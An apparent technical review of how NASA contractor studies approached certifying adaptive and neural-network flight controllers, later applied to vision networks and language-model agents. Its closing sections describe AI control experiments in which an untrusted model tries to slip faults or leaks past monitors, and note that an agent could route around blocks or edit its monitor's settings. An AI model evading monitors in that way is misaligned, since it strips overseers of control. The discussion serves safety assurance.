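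A flight test demonstrates damping only for the weights the network had during that test. An applicant would need other evidence for any other weights, and much of the study concerns evidence that developers cannot yet produce.

The study also recommends new policy documents to bring DO-178C and an updated ARP-4761, the industry guidelines for safety assessment, into the certification process. The FAA had already recognised DO-178C in an advisory circular in 2013, so the DO-178C part was out of date by 2016. The study also calls for ARP-4761 to include a method for building safety cases, which Rushby had proposed for adaptive systems, and for authorities to accept more analysis and simulation in place of tests. These changes would not require new law, but they would considerably change the work of applicants and reviewers.

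The claim also has a narrow basis. The team analysed one controller on paper, left 22 objectives out of its table and excluded pretrained networks. It recommended trying the method on a real adaptive system, suggesting an L1 controller, and continuing through flight tests.

Other work for NASA was more cautious. *Certification Considerations for Adaptive Systems* (Bhattacharyya, Cofer and colleagues, 2015) reported serious barriers to certifying adaptive software. Honeywell returned to the problem with SRI International, a research institute, in *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (Alves, Bhatt and colleagues, 2018). NASA Langley also commissioned *Run Time Assurance as an Alternate Concept to Contemporary Development Assurance Processes* (Peterson, 2020). Its title presents run-time assurance as an alternative to the kind of process that Wilkinson's team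 wanted to keep.

*R and D on Complex Autonomous Systems Assurance*, a 2025 NASA presentation, says that traditional software has an established path to certification, such as DO-178C, but that it is not clear that one exists for autonomous and AI-enabled systems. It describes a consensus that these systems need new assurance techniques and, more importantly, new certification guidelines. The presentation covers a much wider range of systems than the Honeywell controller, so it does not directly contradict the 2016 claim, but it does not support extending that claim to learning systems in general.

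## NASA contractor studies of adaptive and increasingly autonomous aircraft

The Honeywell table of DO-178C objectives covers a single controller. Three other studies for NASA examined wider classes of software, from controllers that learn to systems that might replace a second pilot. The University of York worked on safety cases in 2007, Rockwell Collins and SIFT surveyed algorithms in 2015, and Honeywell and SRI International studied reduced flight crews in 2018.

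### Two families of algorithm and four difficulties

Rockwell Collins, an avionics manufacturer, and Smart Information Flow Technologies (SIFT), a research company, wrote *Certification Considerations for Adaptive Systems* under contract to NASA Langley. They surveyed intelligent and adaptive algorithms for civil aviation, sorted them by approach and looked for certification gaps in each.

The main division is between adaptive control and artificial intelligence (AI). Adaptive control algorithms are meant to keep an aircraft flying well in adverse conditions, while AI algorithms would make high-level decisions that pilots normally make. Borg and colleagues count machine learning and neural networks as AI. The F-15's networks do not fit this division neatly. The sigma-pi network was a neural network that acted as an adaptive controller, and the pretrained network only replaced a table, so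 it neither adapted nor made decisions.

Borg and colleagues list the study's certification difficulties under four headings. The last two columns below apply them to the F-15.

| Difficulty | What certification expects | Pretrained network | Sigma-pi network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive requirements | A complete description of the behaviour | The aerodynamic database can serve as one, if it matches the aircraft | Nobody can list all possible damage |
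| Verifiable requirements | Pass criteria set at design time, and coverage of the source code | Expected outputs exist, but code coverage reveals little about the mapping | Expected outputs depend on what the network has learned |
| Documented design | Detailed records | Some were missing, such as which networks had a restricted range | Engineers can record the learning rule, but not the weights it will produce |
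| Transparent design | A design that regulators can follow, built in a conventional way | Single weights mean little | Each weight multiplies a known input |

The Rockwell Collins and SIFT team considered comprehensive requirements the hardest of the four, and the F-15's experience with the network that learned in flight supports that view. Engineers could read the sigma-pi network's weights, yet it still caused oscillations, so transparency would not have been enough for a regulator to predict how the network would behave.

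Two of the difficulties come partly from how people develop the algorithms. Open-source communities wrote many AI algorithms without certification records, which are hard to reconstruct afterwards. A company could solve this at some expense by redeveloping the algorithm, with no change to the rules. The difficulties with requirements are harder to fix this way, because an authority would first have to decide what counts as a complete description of a system that learns.

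A small pretrained network with a reference table therefore comes closest to fitting the current rules. A controller that learns in flight fits them less well, and software that replaces a pilot's judgment probably fits them least, because there is no table of correct judgments to compare it with.

The conference version of the study, also from 2015, offers mitigation strategies that "may make it possible" to overcome the difficulties. This modest claim is appropriate because the survey did not take any system through certification. Borg and colleagues later reviewed 64 papers on verifying machine learning and found that none of the solutions in them addressed the specification of requirements, the difficulty that the 2015 survey had ranked highest.

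### York's argument for an adaptive controller

The York group started from the argument an applicant would have to make. Its grant, from the US Air Force's European research office, required three reports to NASA covering the existing rules, the state of the art and a general approach to safety cases.

Alexander and colleagues define a system as adaptive if people cannot predict its behaviour from the initial software design, the current and recent inputs, and the state of the hardware. The sigma-pi network meets this definition because its weights may depend on events from much earlier in the flight, but the pretrained network does not. They also suggest calling a system adaptive if a conventional safety argument about it could be misleading. The pretrained network might well meet this second definition, because showing that its program meets Level A does not involve examining the learned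 mapping.

The core of the proposed safety case is that the adaptive system brings a benefit without any increase in risk. The group outlines two ways to argue this:

- **Comparison.** The adaptive system behaves like a conventional one wherever the conventional one is safe, and it is also safe in some conditions where the conventional one is not. Its means of coping with damage must not add risk in the conditions that were already safe.
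- **Reasonable practicability.** The risk is as low as reasonably practicable, a test from British safety practice. The applicant shows that only adaptive techniques can provide the benefit, that reducing the risk further would cost more than it gains, and that the remaining risk is tolerable.

The two arguments can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose that once in every 10 million flight hours an aircraft suffers damage its conventional control law cannot handle, and that an adaptive controller would save half of these aircraft. It would save 50 in a billion flight hours. If faulty learning also destroyed 10 healthy aircraft in that time, the net saving would be 40. An applicant might defend this as reasonably practicable if the authority found the added risk tolerable. The comparison argument would fail, because healthy aircraft would be less safe than before. Ten losses in a billion flight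 hours would also exceed the usual civil target for a catastrophic failure, which is about one in a billion flight hours.

The F-15 flights provide some mixed evidence for the comparison argument. The network helped after the canard failures, but one pilot found sideways control much worse with it after a stabilator failure that he could already handle without it. An assessor could cite the stabilator result as an example of learning making a safe condition worse.

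An applicant making the reasonable-practicability argument would also have to show that simpler designs, such as a table of stored gains or a robust controller with fixed gains, could not have saved the same aircraft. NASA's 2006 flights compared the research control law with and without the network, so they do not settle this either.

### Learning before flight or during it

Of the three studies, York's uses the distinction between pretrained and learning systems most explicitly. If all adaptation happens during development, the safety case needs evidence that the controller handles the aircraft adequately and that developers built it as specified. Ordinary DO-178B records could supply much of the evidence for the second point. A pretrained controller's usefulness depends on how well its training cases represent the failures it will meet, though a network can interpolate between those cases.

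If the controller learns in flight, Alexander and colleagues add further claims. The learning must not make safe conditions less safe or corrupt the normal control functions. The controller should also handle as many kinds of damage as possible. For this last claim, they want an argument that the simulated damage is credible and challenging. They suggest measuring how far the adaptive controller can go beyond the conventional controller's limits before it reaches damage that no controller could handle, but they doubt that a simple measure exists.

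They also treat the advantage of learning in flight as a hypothesis. The project did not test whether a controller would cope better with real damage than with damage its designers had imagined, though this seems intuitive.

When a system's behaviour is unknown, developers can instead assure limits on it. Alexander and colleagues cite earlier York work on a constrained type of neural network, in which developers had assured the bounds and gathered evidence for the safety case as the network learned. They warn that limits on individual actuators could prevent the unusual control movements that a damaged aircraft needs. They prefer to limit the motion of the whole aircraft, or to let such limits override those on the actuators. In the F-15 simulations, however, limits on aircraft motion acted too late after a hardover. The York group said it lacked the expertise to judge whether a monitor could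 have enough information about the aircraft's path, and asked NASA for guidance.

The group's argument patterns are proposals. Safety engineers normally derive such patterns from successful safety cases, but no such cases existed for adaptive flight control, so the group worked from first principles. It thought it "highly improbable" that all its patterns would last.

### Which controller should take over

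The York report outlines two options for when an adaptive controller for damaged aircraft should be in charge. In the first, the system changes mode when it detects or infers from its sensors that the aircraft has left the conditions its normal control law can handle. In the second, the adaptive controller works all the time, so the system needs no such detection.

In *Certification for Adaptive Controls*, Rushby rejects switching to adaptive control because he considers an automatic switchover impossible to certify and thinks that pilots would never use a manual one. He sees little gain in full-time adaptive control because it brings back the original certification difficulties.

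For the undamaged aircraft, Rushby recommends the Simplex architecture, devised by Lui Sha. An untrusted controller flies the aircraft inside an envelope that a certified controller protects. A monitor tracks a Lyapunov function, and when it reaches a set limit, the certified controller takes over. Rushby says that engineers more or less know how to certify such a system. But if the aircraft is damaged, the certified controller may be unable to fly it. Removing the limit would let the untrusted controller continue, but something would have to decide when to remove it, which is the switchover problem again.

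Alexander and colleagues considered nearly the reverse arrangement, with a conventional controller for normal use and adaptive techniques in the monitor. This keeps learning out of ordinary flight, but the monitor would need extensive authority over the aircraft, which they acknowledge could complicate certification.

The earlier numbers help in judging Rushby's objection. Suppose the damage detector raises a false alarm once in 100,000 flight hours. In a billion hours, it would switch control 10,000 times on aircraft without such damage and 100 times on aircraft with it, so 99% of the switches would be mistakes. If the adaptive controller lost one aircraft in every 1,000 mistaken switches, the fleet would lose 10.

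To meet the target of one loss, the controller could fail in no more than one of every 10,000 mistaken switches. By the rule for random tests, about 30,000 simulated switches without a loss would show this with 95% confidence. At 20 seconds each, they would take about a week on one real-time simulator. Airlines could estimate the false-alarm rate by running the detector passively. In a year, 100 aircraft flying 3,000 hours each would accumulate 300,000 hours.

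The word "impossible" therefore seems too strong for the risk to healthy aircraft. But false alarms would probably cluster in turbulence or after sensor faults, when the adaptive controller might also perform badly, so the simulated switches would have to include those conditions. The numbers also do not show that the detector would identify real damage in time.

### Software that takes on part of the crew's work

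The 2018 study covered the flight deck rather than damaged aircraft. "Increasingly autonomous" was already an established term in US aviation, used by the National Academies in a 2014 study of civil aviation research. In *Assurance For Increasingly Autonomous (IA) Safety Critical Systems*, Rushby explains it as flight assistance that uses machine learning or more general AI but stops short of full autonomy. His typical example is a long flight on which one pilot sleeps while the other flies with help from the software.

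Rushby also co-authored the 2018 study with Alves and colleagues. Its central problem is that current safety arguments often rely on pilots to take control when an automated function reaches its limits. If software has replaced one of those pilots, it may have to handle the problem alone or with a human pilot who has a different picture of the aircraft's state.

A single tired pilot on a long flight gives much less protection than the F-15's test pilots and control room did. Alves and colleagues list "never give up" and crew coordination among the challenges.

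They derived requirements from crew resource management, the practices pilots use to share tasks and information and check each other's actions. They used these practices to identify tasks the software would have to take over, such as monitoring instruments, talking to air traffic control and working through checklists. They then wrote property-based requirements, which specify what must be true without specifying how the software should achieve it.

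This is one way to address the difficulty that Rockwell Collins and SIFT considered hardest, because an applicant no longer has to describe every correct action. But a list of properties can leave out something important. In a hypothetical example, software that must keep an aircraft above a safe altitude except when landing could meet that requirement by never descending, so the list would also need to require that the aircraft reach its destination.

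The team looked for hazards using Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which starts from the accidents to avoid, identifies control actions that could lead to them and then looks for the causes of those actions. The study uses landing gear deployment as an example. An analyst might ask what happens if the software lowers the gear too late, at too high a speed or not at all. The same questions apply whether a pilot, an ordinary program or a neural network gives the command, but the causes differ. A network might have misread an altitude, while a pilot might have believed that the software had already lowered the gear.

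### How the 2018 study treats machine learning

Alves and colleagues observe that developers often use machine learning because they cannot write the desired behaviour as explicit logic. Without that logic, it is hard to define strict boundaries between a learned module and the rest of the system. A change in the outside world or a badly chosen training objective can then alter the module's behaviour in ways its developers did not predict.

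The study's verification chapter divides the problem into supervised learning, unsupervised learning (which finds patterns in data without known answers) and reinforcement learning (which learns from rewards). These categories do not determine whether a network is fixed before take-off or keeps learning in flight. Supervised learning produced the F-15's fixed network, but it could also update a network in flight, and developers could freeze a reinforcement-learning policy before take-off. An applicant using the study would still need to decide which evidence stops being valid if training continues in flight.

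Alves and colleagues propose combining evidence from simulation and model checking in an assurance case, a more general form of safety case. They contrast a conventional monitor with "pervasive monitoring", which they regard as a major part of assuring the whole system. They did not set out to recommend one architecture or verification technique. The landing gear analysis, and a logic for reasoning about the safety of agents that they expressed in the proof-checking program PVS, illustrate parts of the approach but do not show that a complete system would be safe.

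### Changing the rules, arguing the case or containing the function

The contractors disagree about formal methods. York concluded in a January 2007 literature survey that formal verification was unattractive for adaptive systems, because engineers would struggle to build accurate models of both the software and its environment. Nine years later, Wilkinson and colleagues based most of their proposals for meeting the DO-178C objectives on formal methods. Alves and colleagues combine formal methods with other evidence. York's objection is persuasive for claims about a damaged aircraft, because nobody knows its true equations, but much less persuasive for a claim that the software keeps each network weight within its limits.

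The studies also differ on how much the rules have to change. Wilkinson's team thought a developer could work within the existing framework, while the Rockwell Collins and SIFT team saw serious barriers in a process that demands complete specification. The York survey concentrated on British defence standards partly because those allow "non-standard" arguments. In a US project that began at NASA Langley in April 2008, Rushby pursued safety cases and wanted formal methods to support them.

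Containing the function could avoid much of this debate, and the approach has gained support since. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) calls run-time assurance, in which a monitor intervenes when the main controller becomes unsafe, the most likely near-term path to certifying advanced controllers. The paper credits the F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system with saving 13 pilots in 12 aircraft. That record shows that automatic intervention can work in service, but it is not evidence about guarding a learned controller, because the F-16 system has no neural network.

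In *Machine Learning and the Unknown Unknowns*, Cofer, who had worked on the 2015 survey, reports a flight demonstration in which such techniques guarded a collision-avoidance system that used neural networks. His company, by then part of Collins Aerospace, also put monitors around a network that estimated an aircraft's position on a taxiway from camera images. In its slides, the company questions whether a monitor and a backup can always be simpler to verify than the learned part. It also lists avoiding unnecessary stops on the runway as a requirement, because an overcautious monitor also creates a hazard.

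A taxiing aircraft can usually stop if its network fails, but an aircraft that only the learned controller can fly has no equivalent fallback, and a single pilot is a weaker fallback than two. In the last two cases, an applicant would still need the product evidence that York asked for. Rob Alexander and John McDermid, who co-wrote the York work, also co-wrote the more recent *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026). A 2024 NASA report on machine-learning components lists kinds of evidence, including coverage, traceability and formal analysis, but does not specify how much is enough for a component of a given criticality.

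## Whether the recommendations hold for deep and general-purpose models

NASA's researchers and contractors wrote their advice mostly with small networks in mind. The F-15's pretrained networks had three to five inputs each, and its sigma-pi network had seven weights in pitch. Each recommendation depends on an assumption that was reasonable at that size but may not hold for three more recent kinds of system.

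ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, is the most similar to the F-15's pretrained network because small fixed networks can replace its very large lookup table. Deep vision networks use camera images, for example to estimate an aircraft's distance from the centre line of a taxiway. General-purpose language models produce text, and they can also run programs, edit files and send messages when developers connect them to tools.

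| Recommendation | Assumption | ACAS Xu networks | Deep vision networks | Language models with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size the training set from the number of weights | More weights always need more data | Met, but weak evidence | Fails | Fails |
| Compare outputs with a reference | Someone knows the right answer | Holds | Only for labelled images | Only for some tasks |
| Bound the error between test points | There are few inputs | Holds | Only close to chosen images | Fails |
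| Have reviewers read slopes or rules | Each input has a meaning | Holds | Fails for pixels | Fails |
| Measure structural coverage | Branches in the code determine behaviour | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Clamp the inputs | Safe conditions are ranges of numbers | Holds | Only for speed, place and weather | Only for the surroundings |
| Monitor for novelty | Dangerous inputs are far from familiar ones | Little needed | Weak | Weak |
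| Prove stability | Equations describe the whole loop | Needs a model of both aircraft | Also needs a model of the camera | No such equations |
| Limit the commands | Harm grows with the size of a command | Built in | Holds for steering | Only for countable actions |
| Revert to something simpler | A simpler system can take over in time | Depends on what remains | Holds on the ground | Holds if the action is reversible |
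| Control the data and weights | Behaviour changes only when they do | Holds | Holds | Fails if the model keeps notes |
| Argue a safety case | Developers can list the hazards | Holds | Mostly holds | Only for a narrow job |

### ACAS Xu: a table with a better reference than the F-15's

*Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Lopez and colleagues, 2016) showed that a neural network could represent an early ACAS Xu table in about a thousandth of the storage. A later prototype uses 45 networks, each with five inputs (a distance, two angles and two speeds), six hidden layers of 50 neurons, and five outputs. The outputs are scores for "no turn needed" and for weak and strong turns to the left and right. The system recommends the option with the lowest score.

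Each network has about 13,000 weights, so the 2002 training-set rule requires 1.3 million examples for an error of 1%. The table covers about 120 million situations, or 2.7 million per network, so the developers had enough data by that rule. Since the table gives the right answer at each of these points, testing the networks on all of them is stronger evidence than showing that there were enough examples.

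Zakrzewski's grid method is also practical with five inputs. At 100 values per input and 6 microseconds per evaluation, checking all 45 networks would take about a month on one processor core. However, the method bounds the error in each score, and an error within that bound can still change the recommendation. If the table scores a left turn at 1.00 and a right turn at 1.03, and each network score is within 0.02 of the table's, the network could return 1.02 for left and 1.01 for right, which reverses the recommendation. Engineers would have to show either that the network ranks the scores in the same order as the table or that both turns are safe whenever the scores are this close.

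Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) wrote a solver called *Reluplex* that can address such questions directly. For any given input, every hidden neuron in these networks is either off or linear, so the solver can search the combinations for an input that breaks a stated rule. For some networks, it proved that the score for "no turn needed" stays below a threshold when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. It also found an input at which one network broke a different rule. A handful of tests can exercise all the code, but testers could not have covered every combination, because 300 neurons that are each on or off have about $2\times10^{90}$ patterns.

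Proving properties of a collision-avoidance network does not prove that the aircraft will avoid each other. Bak and Tran (2022) modelled the whole encounter in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*. Even assuming perfect sensors, an immediate response to advice and another aircraft that flew straight, they found encounters that ended in collisions. The prototype is not the system operators use, but the result matters for the verification method. The F-15 programme's proofs about the Dynamic Cell Structure had the same limitation because they left out the aircraft. *Verification and Validation for AI-Enabled Autonomy*, a student review at NASA Goddard (Lin and Logsdon, 2026), makes the general point that evidence about a model does not automatically extend to the full autonomous system.

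### The training-set rule at a trillion weights

For a model with 1 trillion weights and an allowed error of 1%, the 2002 rule gives

$$N\approx\frac{10^{12}}{0.01}=10^{14}$$

or 100 trillion examples. Large networks do well with far fewer. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained a model with 70 billion weights on 1.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and it outperformed larger models that had seen fewer tokens per weight. The same ratio of 20 tokens per weight would give a trillion-weight model 20 trillion tokens. Neighbouring tokens in a document are far from independent, so it may be fairer to count documents. At 1,000 tokens each, there would be 20 billion, or one five-thousandth of what the rule requires.

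A smaller experiment shows that adjusting the constant would not rescue the rule. In *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2017) trained a network with about 1.65 million weights on 50,000 small photographs in ten categories. The rule asks for 165 million photographs at 1% error. With 50,000, it predicts an error of

$$e\approx\frac{1{,}650{,}000}{50{,}000}=33$$

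which is meaningless, since an error rate cannot exceed 1. The network classified about 86% of new photographs correctly. The researchers then gave every training photograph a random label and trained the same network again. It learned the random labels perfectly but did no better than guessing on new photographs, getting about 10% right.

Both runs had the same number of weights and the same number of examples. Any formula that uses only those two numbers must give the same answer for both, so it cannot distinguish a network that has learned something useful from one that has memorised noise.

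Pullum writes that there are no strong guarantees of when a data set is large enough, and that the data must also cover the conditions of use. Developers of a vision network can at least list runways, lighting and weather, but nobody has a comparable list for a general-purpose language model.

The rule of thumb for random tests still applies to networks of any size, because it does not depend on the number of weights. However, the tests must resemble the inputs the network will receive in service and must not have appeared in its training data, which is hard to guarantee when developers collect training text from much of the internet.

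### Taxiing by camera

Neural networks are also hardest to avoid in vision. In *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer (2025) give perception in poor visibility as an example of a problem that conventional engineering cannot readily solve.

Boeing's TaxiNet, a research network that NASA and university groups have analysed, takes a colour image of 360 by 200 pixels and estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading error. The image contains 216,000 numbers. Testing even two values of each would need a number of test points that is about 65,000 digits long. The grid bound also becomes useless. In the earlier example, eight inputs gave a largest possible error of 0.091. With the same constant, spacing and grid error, 216,000 inputs give

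$$0.02+0.5\times0.05\times\sqrt{216{,}000}\approx11.6$$

If the output were in metres, this error could put the aircraft anywhere on a taxiway 23 metres wide.

Formal tools can still prove local robustness, a more modest property, which means that a network's answer stays the same for every input within a small distance of a chosen one. In *Verification of the learned model*, Grese and Pasareanu acknowledge that this covers only small regions around individual points, so they enlarge the regions by grouping similar inputs that have the same label and verifying the area around each group's centre. The software could then use the verified regions as guards during operation. But such a proof doesn't show that the answer at the chosen point was right, and fog or low sun can change an image much more than the proven distance allows.

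Novelty monitors have a related problem. Suppose each of an image's 216,000 numbers runs from 0 to 1. Brightening the whole scene by adding 0.02 to every number moves the image a Euclidean distance of $0.02\sqrt{216{,}000}\approx9.3$. A distant vehicle that covers 10 by 10 pixels and changes each of their 300 numbers by 0.5 moves the image only 8.7, so a monitor using this distance would treat the brighter scene as more unusual than the vehicle. Engineers can instead measure distance between features that a network extracts from the images, but they then need evidence about that network too.

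*Closed-Loop Analysis of Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Pasareanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023), which included work from NASA Ames, analyzes a vision-based system without reasoning about pixels. The researchers measured how often TaxiNet made each kind of error on a set of images and replaced the camera and the network with those probabilities. A model checker could then calculate the chance that the aircraft would leave the taxiway, with and without runtime guards. This gives an assessor a number for the whole system, which most of the F-15 evidence did not.

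The chance that a network misreads several images in a row depends on the images and on whether its errors are independent. If it misreads 1% of images and its errors are independent, the chance of misreading three particular images in a row is one in a million. But a wet patch that causes an error in one image will probably cause errors in the next two, so the chance could be close to 1%.

Command limits work well during taxiing. An aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second and pointing 10 degrees off course moves sideways by about 0.87 metres each second. With 5 metres to spare, a monitor and the brakes have almost six seconds to act. During a landing roll at 70 metres per second, even a 2-degree error moves the aircraft sideways by 2.4 metres each second, and it cannot stop quickly. The same network could therefore be easy to contain during taxiing and very hard during landing.

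Developers can also choose a use in which failure leaves the crew no worse off than without the system. The Swiss company Daedalean developed PilotEye, which looks for other aircraft in camera images. AOPA, a pilots' association, describes it as a redundancy to existing traffic-avoidance systems, so if PilotEye misses an aircraft, the pilot still has those systems and can look out the window. According to AIN (2025), Daedalean was seeking approval at Level C, had completed two of the four audits, and expected certification by the end of 2025. It is unclear whether PilotEye was certified.

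### NASA's plans and the regulators' position in late 2026

NASA turned from individual controllers to autonomy as a whole. In May 2022 it held a workshop with Boeing in California to prepare a roadmap (Boeing and NASA, *2022 Autonomy Verification & Validation Workshop*, 2022), which NASA published in 2023. The roadmap covers autonomous aircraft for services such as air taxis and extends to 2045, according to *Autonomy Verification & Validation Roadmap and Vision 2045*, a summary by the Center for Autonomy, a University of Texas group that helped write the roadmap. The roadmap is a research plan, so an applicant still has to find acceptance criteria elsewhere.

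Outside NASA, Aviation Week's *Agility Matters* (2024) calls runtime assurance useful for enforcing boundaries on autonomous systems. Runtime assurance is the approach closest to the F-15's limiter. Lin and Logsdon review formal methods, benchmarking, testing and runtime methods, and they also favour several layers of evidence over any single method.

In late 2026, aviation standards bodies are preparing to allow fixed neural networks in less critical functions, but not yet networks that learn in flight. SAE International, an engineering standards body, and EUROCAE have worked on a joint standard since 2019, partly out of concern about the lack of traceability from requirements to a trained model's low-level design. Their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) limits the first edition to non-adaptive models trained offline with supervised learning, and excludes any function above Level C. The first ballot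 drew about 1,800 comments, and the target date has slipped from June to 31 December 2026, according to EUROCAE's *WG-114*. A report on reinforcement learning is due in mid-2027.

Both F-15 networks would fall outside the scope of this first edition. The sigma-pi network learned in flight. The pretrained network was fixed and trained with supervised learning, but it supplied data to a flight controller that would be Level A in civil use.

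Regulators are moving in the same order. The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance separates "learned" systems, which stay fixed, from "learning" systems, which keep changing. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) accepts that passing requirements down from one level to the next may not fully describe a learned system's behaviour. EASA's first proposed rules, from November 2025, cover supervised and unsupervised learning and leave generative AI for later, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. As of September 2026, EASA still had to respond to comments on the proposal, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. EASA's (2026) draft concept paper, released in June, adds reinforcement learning and operations without a human present, but it is guidance, not a rule. In the United States, a House committee approved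 an aircraft certification bill in September with no AI-specific provisions, according to AVweb's *House Panel Advances AAM Certification Bill*.

### When the output is text or a computer command

A language model's weights usually stay fixed during use, like those of a pretrained network, but its behaviour still depends on everything in its context, which is the text it can currently see. A context of 100,000 tokens, each chosen from 50,000 possibilities, has about $10^{470{,}000}$ combinations. Many agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with tools, also save notes and read them later. For assurance purposes, these notes give the agent a learned state space, even though its weights don't change. Nguyen advised designers of adaptive systems to use as few adaptive parameters as possible, whereas free-text notes act like a very large number of them.

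An input envelope is the hardest of the F-15's protections to reproduce for an AI agent. The F-15's software could clamp a Mach number of 1.8 because it was outside the trained range, but a range check on the characters in a web page can't reveal an instruction to send the user's files to a stranger. Developers can instead restrict which websites, accounts and machines the agent can reach. This limits where harm can happen, but it doesn't stop the agent from behaving badly within those limits.

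A command limit works only where larger commands are more dangerous, as with pitch acceleration. Computer commands often can't be ranked this way, because a command that deletes one folder may differ by a single character from one that deletes them all. Developers can still limit what they can count. If an agent can pay invoices of up to \$200 each and \$1,000 a day in total, no single mistake costs more than \$200, but repeated small mistakes could lose \$30,000 in a month without exceeding either limit. The F-15's floating limiter had the same weakness with slowly growing commands.

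For an agent, the counterpart of reversion is stopping it and restoring a saved copy of whatever it changed. This works easily for a file but not for a sent email or a leaked password. Stopping an agent halfway through moving a database can also do damage, so developers have to let it work on a copy and make the change in one step at the end.

A person or another program has to approve any action that cannot be undone before the agent takes it. An agent that proposes an action every five seconds proposes 720 an hour. At one minute per action, reviewing them all would take twelve people working without a break, so an automatic monitor has to select the few that people look at.

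### Whether the F-15 architecture carries over

*AI Control* (Greenblatt, Shlegeris and colleagues, 2023) tested an arrangement much like the one Sha devised for flight control. A capable but untrusted model writes programs, a weaker, trusted model looks for hidden faults, and people check a limited number of the results. The researchers assume the capable model is trying to get a fault past the checks, and search for the strategy most likely to succeed. These protections do not require anyone to understand the capable model's weights, just as a floating limiter contains a hardover whatever caused it.

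*A Sketch of an AI Control Safety Case* (Korbak, Clymer and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to an agent inside an AI company that must not leak sensitive information. One team builds models that try to leak it in a test environment, which provides the product evidence that the York group wanted. The safety case rests on three claims: that this team tried hard enough, that the protections work at least as well in real use as in the tests, and that the developers estimate the remaining risk cautiously.

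EASA offers a simpler route for software tools, which may not need qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies their output. A developer could let a language model write flight software and then apply every DO-178C objective to the result, as if a person had written it. Nobody would have to trust the model, but the developer would save only the effort of writing the code. This approach would not work if the same model also wrote the requirements and tests, because the checks would no longer be independent.

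There are good reasons to doubt that the architecture carries over to general-purpose models. The F-15's conventional control law could fly the healthy aircraft without the network. No simpler system can do everything a general-purpose model does, so the fallback is often to do nothing. The F-15 team also tuned its limits in a simulator, for failures it had chosen. An agent working on the open internet has no comparable simulator, and limits strict enough to be safe for every task would remove much of the reason for using a general model.

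The sigma-pi network also could not work around its limiter. It could only return a number, and a fault that produced a large number was as likely to trip the limiter the tenth time as the first. An agent can read an error message, conclude that one approach is blocked and try another. If it can edit the file that holds the monitor's settings, those settings offer no protection. The F-15 had a mild version of this flaw because the limiter's thresholds passed through the network's computer. The checksum that protected them would catch accidental changes, but not changes made by a program that could also calculate a new checksum.

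Doubts about the recommendations are strongest for open-ended work and weakest for jobs with a short list of permitted actions. Nearly the whole F-15 scheme can apply to an agent that drafts replies for a person to send, with the draft as the limited command and the person as the fallback. Very little of it can apply to an agent with an administrator's password on a company's network, because that agent is permitted to switch off the protections.
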